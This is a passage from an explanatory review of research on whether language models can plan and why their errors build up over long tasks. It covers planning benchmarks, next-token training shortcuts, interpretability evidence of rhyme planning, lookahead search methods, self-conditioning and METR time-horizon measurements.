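GPT-5.2 did even better on a narrower test in *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It solved all 48 problems in Blocksworld and all 48 in Grippers, where robots carry objects between rooms, taking an average of about 102 seconds per problem. The planning program OPTIC solved 45.8% of the Blocksworld problems and 64.6% of the Grippers problems, and Fast Downward solved 27.1% and 14.6%.

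The researchers chose these problems to be hard for the planning programs, and stopped each run after 300 seconds. The results show that GPT-5.2 can solve some large problems that the programs could not solve in that time, but not that it is the better planner in general. Smaller models can still fail badly. In another experiment in the paper, where plans also had to obey safety rules, GPT-5 Nano solved only 18% of the Blocksworld problems and 20% of the ferry problems.

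*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparently contradictory result. It tests models on a version of Sokoban reduced to a straight corridor, with a player at one end, a goal at the other and one box in between. The only sensible plan is to keep moving in the same direction. Yet GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B all grew less accurate once the solution needed more than 25 moves, and failed completely in the longest corridors.

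This test probably measures counting more than planning. The model must work out the corridor's length from a row of identical characters and then write exactly that many identical moves. Monti and colleagues suggest that small counting errors explain the decline. A long Blocksworld plan names a different block at almost every step, so it is easier to keep track of one's place. The two GPT models ran at a medium reasoning setting with a limit of 32,768 tokens, so they might do better with more reasoning effort.

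### What remains of the claim that models can't plan

The general claim that language models can't plan is now false. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved many new planning problems that were much larger than those GPT-4 had failed, and they still solved many when meaningful names were removed from the problems. Kambhampati's group had already narrowed its position in 2024, when Valmeekam and colleagues described o1 as an approximate reasoner and earlier models as approximate retrievers.

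Their practical objections have held up better. One was cost. In 2024, running 100 problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4, while Fast Downward solved each one in about a quarter of a second on a personal computer. The other was that a model's plans aren't guaranteed to be correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks in the 2026 comparison. A planning program that can't solve a task normally returns nothing, but a model may return an invalid plan that looks valid, so users who need a correct plan still have to check it.

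*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), also from the group, warns that treating a model's written reasoning as thinking can mislead people about what the model can do and whether its answers are correct. Kambhampati returned to the subject in a July 2026 talk, *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models*. The warning doesn't affect the scores above, because VAL checks only the final plan.

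### Outside the puzzle

In a formal problem, the facts and the goal are complete and exact. But in a real delivery, the customer may ask for the package "soon" without giving a time, the package may not be in the warehouse listed in the records, and a road may close after the truck has left. The planner then has to clarify the goal, look for missing information and change the plan along the way.

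*PlanBench* covers a small part of this with a replanning test, in which an unexpected event changes a block's position during the plan and the model has to continue from the new state. GPT-4 succeeded 48.1% of the time. But the prompt included exactly what had changed, and in real work, noticing the change is often the difficult part.

Language models can also start from an ordinary request and ask questions or make reasonable assumptions, while a planning program can't start until somebody has translated the situation into PDDL. Formal tests leave out this advantage, so the 245 tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved don't show how useful it would be for everyday planning.

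Results are weaker when a model has to interpret a scene first. *Plan-Bench* (2026), which is unrelated to the older *PlanBench*, tests image-capable models on spatial, temporal and planning questions about physical environments. On the multi-step planning questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.0%, Claude Opus 4.8 63.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.9%. These scores depend on both perception and planning, so a model could fail because it misread the scene, even if it could have solved the same problem from a written list of facts.

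## Why do models choose steps that look good now and fail later?

A model can choose a poor step because it evaluates how promising the step looks at the time, without working out where it leads. Ordinary next-token training can encourage this, and a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each token. But language models do look ahead to some extent, and writing out a chain of thought lets them look much further.

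### When the better-looking move loses

In the earlier Blocksworld problem, C sits on A, B stands beside them, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A simple way to score a move is to count how many of these two conditions hold after it.

| First move | Conditions met afterwards | Shortest full plan that starts this way |
|---|---|---|
| Put B on C | 1 of 2 | 10 actions |
| Put C on the table | 0 of 2 | 6 actions |

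Putting B on C scores higher, but B and C then have to come off A. A move's value, unlike its score, depends on the best result that can follow from it, so putting C on the table is better. A method that always takes the move with the highest immediate score is called greedy.

Here the greedy choice wastes four actions, but some mistakes can't be undone. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, describe a decision tree with two first moves. The first has the higher score but leads to a dead end, while the second leads to a reward. A greedy method takes the first move and gets nothing, however large the reward. Keeping the eight best-scoring moves open can also fail, because a larger tree could have nine dead ends that all score higher than the right move. Looking one move further ahead would find the reward.

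### A shortcut during training

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that ordinary training can prevent a model from learning to plan ahead. They distinguish this from the familiar worry that small errors accumulate as a model writes, in which case the model may have learned a good plan but fail to carry it out.

Their test uses a star-shaped graph, in which several paths of equal length start from one point. Suppose the start is 4, the goal is 9, and the two paths are 4→7→2→9 and 4→5→8→1. The model sees the connections in random order, along with the start and the goal, and has to write 4, 7, 2, 9.

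During training, the model predicts each number from the correct numbers before it. To predict the 2, it only has to find the connection that begins with 7, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. The shortcut doesn't work for the first choice, because 4 leads to both 7 and 5. To choose correctly, the model has to trace the path back from 9 to 2 and from 2 to 7.

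Once the model has learned the shortcut, it can learn this backward search only from training on the first choice, which gives little guidance. If the search takes four operations and each could be any of ten, there are 10,000 combinations. A combination with three correct operations usually gives a wrong answer, just like one with none, so the model gets no sign that it is close.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 examples for each type of graph. The table shows the results for the largest, GPT-2 Large, which was pretrained on ordinary text. "Hidden answer" means dummy tokens replaced the correct answer in the model's input, which made the shortcut impossible. "Reversed answer" means the model wrote the path from the goal back to the start.

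| Graph | Ordinary training | Hidden answer | Reversed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 points | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 paths of 20 points | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 paths of 5 points | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 paths of 5 points | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 paths of 5 points | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

With ordinary training, the model did no better than picking a path at random. When the researchers gave it a random first step on graphs with up to ten paths, it followed that path to the end almost every time, even when the path missed the goal. It had therefore learned the shortcut. Reversing the answer made the task easy because each point has only one connection leading into it.

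Hiding the answer worked on some graphs but made the task too hard on others, and the two smaller models mostly failed with it. In the successful runs, the model learned the later points first, which suggests it was working backwards from the goal.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that models trained on novels learn to write plot twists the same way, inventing the twist first and the explanation afterwards. They didn't test this, and they acknowledge that the failure may not extend to ordinary text or larger models.

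### How general is the failure?

Small changes to the training are enough to remove the failure. Frydenlund (2024) found in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* that models could learn the task in other settings and that part of the difficulty came from how the graph was presented. Frydenlund (2025) kept next-token training in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* but hid or randomly replaced some of the correct points in the model's input. In the example above, the model might have to predict the 2 without seeing the 7. To do that, it has to work back one step from the goal, which is part of the search it needs for the first choice.

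On this account, the star graph is hard partly because it contains only one real decision, so a model gets no practice on easier versions of it. Frydenlund calls the broader claim against next-token prediction unfounded or at least extremely limited. But these experiments used very small models, and the task still became harder as the graphs grew. They show that next-token training can teach this kind of search, not how often it does so in practice.

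Another remedy is to train the model to predict several future tokens at once, though it still writes one at a time when in use. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100% on graphs with two paths of five points. They analysed a simplified two-layer model and proved that the extra prediction teaches the first layer to find the goal, and that the second layer then finds the point leading to it.

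The shortcut can't be the whole explanation, because multi-token training also helped on branching trees, where every step requires a real choice. Ordinary training did better on these trees with more data or a larger model, but it usually still trailed multi-token training. On Boolean satisfiability problems, predicting seven tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5%. On Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

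Other results are less encouraging. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that models trained to predict four tokens failed on graphs with five paths of length five, while a model trained to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear solved them perfectly. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that predicting extra tokens made models worse at predicting the next one. The benefit of predicting extra tokens seems to depend heavily on the task and the details of training.

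### How much work fits into one token?

Looking ahead also takes computation. Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can do many calculations in parallel, but it can't start without the results of the layer below. A model with 80 layers can therefore do only about 80 layers' worth of sequential work before it picks a token.

Suppose someone shuffles five cups through a long series of swaps. The effect of each swap depends on where the cups are at that point. If a model has to name the final order immediately, it must process the whole series within its layers. If it can write down the order after each swap, it can read the latest order from its context and run through its layers again for the next swap. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a network's depth limits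 how much sequential work it can do without a chain of thought, while a chain of T steps allows about T sequential computations.

Theorists describe this limit using TC<sup>0</sup>, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve however long the input is. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that nearly all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside this class. With an unlimited chain, a transformer can simulate any computer program. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but that growth in proportion to the input is enough for tasks such as following the cups.

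These proofs concern inputs that can grow without limit while the model stays the same size, so they don't show that a particular model will fail on a particular short problem. The claim that tasks such as the cup problem lie outside TC<sup>0</sup> also rests on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. The proofs establish what a transformer could compute with the right internal settings, which training may never find. A model can use a chain of thought to compare several options, but it can also use it to justify the first one it generated.

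*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how far models could look ahead on star graphs when they had to name the correct first point immediately, without writing anything down. A small transformer trained from scratch managed paths of three steps, GPT-4o managed five after extra training, and GPT-5.4 managed seven with its reasoning turned off and worked examples in the prompt. The standard was low, because a model passed if it did detectably better than chance with at least one number of paths. When models could write out the route backwards from the goal, they learned to solve 20-step problems after only 20 training updates.

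These low limits came mainly from the difficulty of discovering the method from final answers alone, as Bachmann and Nagarajan had argued, rather than from the number of layers. Adding layers to the small transformer didn't help. Large models trained on shorter paths could handle up to eight steps, but training them directly on paths of six to eight steps left them guessing. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead when trained on a mix of short and long problems.

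### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Ordinary training can also produce lookahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending with "a starving rabbit". The researchers at Anthropic, Claude's developer, had expected the model to write word by word without much forethought.

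Researchers looked for features, which are patterns in a model's activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. This alone doesn't prove that the model was planning, because the model may not have used that information. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between information that researchers can read from a model's activity and information that the model uses to produce its output.

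Lindsey and colleagues therefore changed the features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they added a feature for "green", the model ended the line with that word and changed the rest of the line to suit it. After a line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The researchers added either "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the added word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the change had an effect only when they made it at the line break.

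The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features made "like" more probable, which set up the comparison with a starving rabbit. This is strong evidence that the model chose an ending and wrote towards it. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

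Other models show weaker versions of this ability. *What's the plan?* (2026) found signs of planning in even the smallest models it tested, with stronger signs in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), changing Qwen3's rhyme features changed the rhyme in the versions with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The words before the rhyme didn't necessarily fit the new one any better, so these models seemed to choose a rhyme without planning much of the text leading up to it.

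Models' ability to plan rhymes is evidence that next-token training can produce more than word-by-word improvisation. But a model could plan rhymes well and still fail on a star graph, where the first choice depends on an exact series of connections. A rhyme is a single target a few words away, and many different words can lead up to it.

### Simulating the future before each step

A surrounding program can make a model look further ahead than it does by itself. Wang and colleagues tested this with questions about a knowledge graph, a network of facts. To find where a film's director was born, for example, the model has to follow one link from the film to the director and another from the director to the birthplace. The researchers gave the model a part of the network that always contained a route to the answer, so missing information couldn't explain a failure.

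Their method, FLARE, repeats this process before every move:

1. A language model proposes up to eight possible moves.
2. The program runs 16 simulations of up to three moves each.
3. A language model scores each simulated path as a whole, and the program reuses earlier scores for very similar paths.
4. The program adds the path's score to the running average of every move on that path.
5. It makes the first move with the highest average, then starts again from the new position.

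The fourth step is how a later result changes an earlier choice. To decide which moves to simulate, the program uses this formula:

priority = average score + 1.4 × √(ln *N* / (*n* + 1))

Here *N* is the number of simulations so far from the current position, and *n* is the number of those that used this move. Suppose move A has an average score of 0.3 after eight simulations, and move B has 0.2 after two. Their priorities are about 1.0 and 1.4, so the program tries B again. If the new path scores 0.9, B's average rises to 0.43 and B becomes the preferred move.

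The researchers compared FLARE with a greedy method, beam search (which keeps the eight best-scoring partial paths) and a simple two-step lookahead. The first three columns of results show accuracy on three sets of questions, averaged over four models and two agent programs. A trap is a first move with a high immediate score but much worse prospects than another available move.

| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | Chose a trap first | Recovered after first error |
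|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Two-step lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

FLARE was the most accurate on all three sets. Llama 3.1 8B using FLARE beat the much stronger GPT-4o using the greedy method in five of six comparisons. FLARE needs more computation per move, but Wang and colleagues report that it also did better when the methods used the same total number of tokens. When they forced every method to start with a correct move, the differences in accuracy disappeared, so the first choice mattered most. The trap figures are less informative because the researchers defined traps using the same immediate score that the greedy method follows.

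Wang and colleagues' experiments don't support their broad conclusion that step-by-step reasoning is not planning and that better reasoning can't close the gap. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which were all released in 2024 and are not reasoning models. Their proofs apply to any method that relies only on immediate scores, but a model's preference for a step can already reflect what comes later, as the rhymes show. A reasoning model can also compare several continuations in its chain of thought before it acts. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved hundreds of formal planning problems without an outside search program.

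One of the FLARE paper's own results supports the same conclusion. In ALFWorld, the text-based household game that Reflexion also used, FLARE completed 77.8% of tasks, compared with 61.3% for an ordinary agent. But an agent that learned to reason through reinforcement learning reached 77.4% without FLARE's search.

Lookahead also has limits. Wang and colleagues prove that a method counting rewards only three moves ahead can miss every reward that arrives on the fourth. In a task of 21 moves, it could miss five such rewards in a row. A program also has to predict what each move will do. That is easy in a network of facts, but an agent can't send a customer an email to see what happens and then take it back.

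## Why do errors build up over long tasks?

Errors build up because a long task gives a model many chances to make a mistake, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. A mistake can also make later ones more likely, at least in models that answer without reasoning first. But models can now finish much longer tasks than in 2023, partly because a small gain in accuracy on each step makes a large difference over hundreds of steps.

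### The arithmetic of many steps

The simplest account assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability *p*, that the steps are independent, and that the model never repairs a mistake. The chance of completing *n* steps without error is then:

success rate = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>

Setting this to 50% and solving for *n* gives the horizon length, which is the number of steps the model completes without error half the time:

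horizon length = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

| Step accuracy | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Horizon length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the model can complete half the time, from 69 steps to 138. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short tests can therefore make progress seem to be slowing while models are becoming able to complete much longer tasks.

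Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used similar arithmetic in a debate at New York University in March 2023, where he showed a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Most language models are autoregressive, meaning that they build an answer from their own earlier output. LeCun treated each token as a step. He argued that if every token has a fixed chance of taking the answer off course, and the model can't get back, then a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong.

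Reasoning models don't fit this prediction. At 99.9% accuracy per token, a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens would contain no errors about once in 22,000 attempts, yet reasoning models often reach the right answer after writing more than that. One reason is that most tokens carry little risk, since choosing "so" over "therefore" can't ruin a proof. Another is that a model can correct its mistakes. If it corrects nine out of ten, a step accuracy of 99% has the same effect as 99.9%, and the horizon grows from 69 steps to 693.

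How much repair helps depends on the model and the task. The non-reasoning models that Tsui tested often failed to recover from errors in their own replies. An agent that has deleted a file without a backup may notice the mistake immediately but be unable to undo it.

### A long task with nothing to plan

Failure on a long task can come from a bad plan, missing knowledge or a mistake in carrying out the plan. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that rules out the first two. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the user names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the first word is "apple" (12) and the second is "chair" (−5), the correct total is 12 after the first turn and 7 after the second.

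The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted more turns than smaller ones, even though the task needs no extra knowledge. The models were also much more accurate when they had to only look up numbers or only add them.

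Qwen3-32B's step accuracy must have fallen as the task went on. If it had been constant, it would have needed to be about 95.5% for the model to reach 50% at turn 15, but it started close to 100%. Even a slow decline greatly shortens a model's horizon. A model that starts at 99% and loses a tenth of a percentage point with each step has a horizon of 29 steps, instead of the 69 it would have at a constant 99%.

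Carrying a wrong total forward doesn't explain the decline in per-turn accuracy either, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Either the growing length of the context or the errors in it could have caused the decline. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

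Both explanations were partly right. Even with an error-free history, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Adding errors to the history reduced it further. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors because its context contains its own errors.

Larger models solved only the first problem. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the cause is the ability that lets a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. A model that has learned to continue patterns may also continue a pattern of wrong sums.

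Asking Gemma 3 models to recheck their total on every turn helped at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Rechecking made little difference to Qwen3's reasoning models, which sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while doing it. Majority voting on each turn helped only slightly.

Deleting older turns worked better. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate considerably longer when its context held only the most recent turns, because they contained fewer of its errors. But this task is unusually well suited to deletion, since the model needs only the dictionary, the latest total and the next word. Deleting a coding agent's early turns might remove the user's instructions along with the agent's mistakes.

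### What reasoning changes

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues turned on the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong. Prompting a model that lacked reasoning training to write a chain of thought didn't eliminate self-conditioning.

Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to favor a correct answer over the most likely continuation. The improvement may instead come from Qwen3 discarding its reasoning from earlier turns, which lets it approach each turn afresh. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The result also may not hold for other reasoning models, since GPT-OSS-20B grew less accurate as it revised its answers in the *Contextual Drag* experiments.

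Reasoning also let models do far more in a single reply. In a separate test, the researchers gave each model a whole list of words at once and searched for the longest list it could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't handle more than six words. With reasoning, the results were:

| Model | Steps in one reply at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
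| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply an accuracy of about 99.99% per step, and Claude Sonnet 4's about 99.95%. A test of single steps would barely show that difference, yet GPT-5 could handle a list five times as long. These results aren't comparable with Qwen3-32B's 15 turns because the success threshold and the format were different.

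In principle, a transformer can add a list of numbers in parallel, so a future model might learn to do this task without writing anything down. The researchers therefore repeated the test by having models multiply two-by-two tables of numbers (matrices), which theorists believe must be done one step at a time. Without a chain of thought, no model could multiply even two matrices, but reasoning again raised the limit substantially.

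Both tasks are artificial, and success on them doesn't guarantee success on real work. To look for self-conditioning elsewhere, Sinha and colleagues examined another team's annotated records of failed agents. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on the household game ALFWorld. In one WebShop case, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are rough, because an agent may repeat a bad search for lack of a better idea rather than by copying its own errors.

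### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made steadily larger. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a resting place and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. As the researchers added disks, the models' success rate fell to zero. The researchers took such collapses as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

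Each added disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, since *n* disks need 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. The table shows what would happen to a model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

This looks like a sudden collapse when plotted against the number of disks, even though the model's ability to choose and write the next move never changes. Sinha and colleagues argue that the Apple results reflect failures of execution, because the models followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong. Apple also found that giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't prevent the collapse, so not knowing what to do was probably not the main obstacle.

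Alex Lawsen raised a different objection in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The longest solutions came close to the models' output limit, and some larger versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. Lawsen also reported that models did well when asked for a short program that prints the moves. That task tests knowledge of the method without requiring thousands of error-free steps.

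These replies don't account for everything in the Apple paper. On River Crossing, a model could fail after only a few moves, too early for small errors to have built up. The models also wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, although they had room for more, and compounding errors wouldn't cause that. Execution failures are therefore a good explanation for the Tower of Hanoi results but not for the results on all four puzzles. Sinha and colleagues didn't test the Tower of Hanoi, so their experiment shows only that execution failures can produce this kind of collapse.

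The limit was not permanent. GPT-5, released two months later, produced a valid plan for one of Corrêa and colleagues' elevator problems. The plan had 1,729 steps, more than a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi needs.

### Websites, files and databases

Real tasks depart from the simple formula in more ways than the running sum does. Steps differ in difficulty, an early choice changes what is possible later, and the agent may not find out that a step has failed. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied such failures in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, using GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

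The researchers measured a task's length by the fewest actions that could complete it, so an agent's wasted actions didn't count. For example, buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions, from searching to checking out. The researchers then made tasks longer by adding necessary steps or combining several tasks into one, and collected more than 3,100 records of agents at work.

Success declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came almost at once for the simulated robots, early on websites, and later in databases and operating systems. Constant, independent errors would cause the largest loss at the start and smaller losses afterwards, so the later parts of a task may have been riskier than the earlier ones. But the researchers plotted success against the number of subtasks, and each extra subtask could add several actions, which may account for some of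 the drop.

Wang, Bai and colleagues sorted the failures into seven categories. They regard the last three in the table as mostly specific to long tasks.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | A command fails for lack of permission, and the agent carries on as if it had worked |
| Instruction | Told to put a block in a bowl of a different colour, a robot chooses a bowl of the same colour |
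| False assumption | The agent assumes that every database table records when each entry was created |
| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before it has finished transferring the data |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent filters for new products but later puts a refurbished one in the cart |
| History error accumulation | An early table wrongly includes deleted records, and all later analyses use that table |
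| Memory limitation | The agent loses figures it read earlier because they no longer fit in its context |

In the database example of accumulating errors, every later calculation may be correct but starts from a faulty table. With self-conditioning, by contrast, the later steps themselves go wrong more often. A fresh context would help with self-conditioning but would leave the faulty table in place.

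Forgetting and memory limitation also need different fixes. In the shopping example, the instruction to buy a new product was still in the context but the agent failed to use it, so a larger context window wouldn't have helped. Repeating the instruction just before the purchase might have helped.

A language model assigned the categories, and its labels agreed well with a human annotator's on 40 failures. Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures are the main obstacles, though this depends on what counts as planning. They also conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to remove these obstacles, but this is a prediction from models released in 2025.

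Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about planning. They gave agents short human plans, with about three subgoals each, for 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. Even with these plans, GPT-5 nano succeeded on 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3%. All three are small, inexpensive models, so these scores don't show what the best models of 2026 could do with the same plans.

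The low scores had little to do with length. GPT-5 nano took about seven actions per task with the human plans, and if those actions were independent, its 36.4% success rate implies about 87% accuracy per action. About a third of actions changed nothing on the page, and when the agent jumped to a web address, the page didn't exist 32% of the time. The agent's design also mattered. When GPT-5 nano had to write out each action and its target, 34% of its actions were invalid, compared with 2% when it chose from a numbered list.

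The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Aghzal and colleagues count choosing which button to click as execution, because the human plan covers only the subgoals. Wang, Bai and colleagues count choosing a wrong action as a planning error, so the same wrong click could be an execution failure in one study and a planning failure in the other.

Aghzal and colleagues also found that agents did substantially better when they could replace a failed plan once. The new plans were less like the human ones but easier to carry out, because the agents had by then seen how the website worked. The simple formula leaves out this effect, since it doesn't account for the information that agents can gain from mistakes on real tasks, only the damage.

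### How long a task can models finish now?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person, so it does not have to decide what counts as a step. In METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed experts on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same ones. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate, though the model may finish much faster than a person.

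These horizons have grown quickly. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In January 2026, Cotra had expected the best model to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that models' abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly but had become harder to measure. Before an update that added much longer tasks, METR's chart showed the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

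If each model made mistakes at a constant rate per hour of human work, the increase in horizon from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would mean that the rate fell to about a fifth in six months. This figure is rough because the estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. The increase does show that LeCun's argument does not imply a fixed limit on the length of task a language model can complete.

The trend is more certain than any single figure. Cotra reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon, partly because METR's older set had few very long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor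 of 2.3 in either direction.

Each doubling also doesn't represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

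The horizons also apply mainly to tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from METR's results with figures from OpenAI and Google about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred the METR horizons from other benchmark scores, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but the large gap suggests that everyday research work is much harder for models than METR's tasks of the same length.

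### What a 50% threshold hides

Few people would give a day's work to a system that fails half the time, and a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, is much shorter when the required rate is higher. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, quotes METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5 as 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. With a constant error rate, the 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes. The lower figure suggests that some fairly short tasks are hard for GPT-5 for reasons other than length.

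A model with a 50% success rate might complete half of the tasks every time and the other half never, or it might have an even chance on every task. In the first case, a user can learn which tasks to delegate. In the second, one success at a task is little help in predicting whether the model will succeed at it again.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this kind of inconsistency on very easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions in groups of four, each with an original question and three close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers tested 18 models on each question repeatedly.

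The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. Requiring every try to succeed lowers a score by itself, since four independent tries at 97% would all succeed only 89% of the time.

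The test overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only original questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Problems with reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are weaker evidence about text-based work such as programming. Each question needs only one reply, so the test doesn't measure how errors build up within a task.

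All five of the best models succeeded at least once in four tries on every group of questions, so their failures came more from inconsistency than from a lack of ability. A second attempt will often succeed where the first failed, but that helps only if there is a way to tell the right answer from the wrong one.

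## What does a reliable outside checker add?

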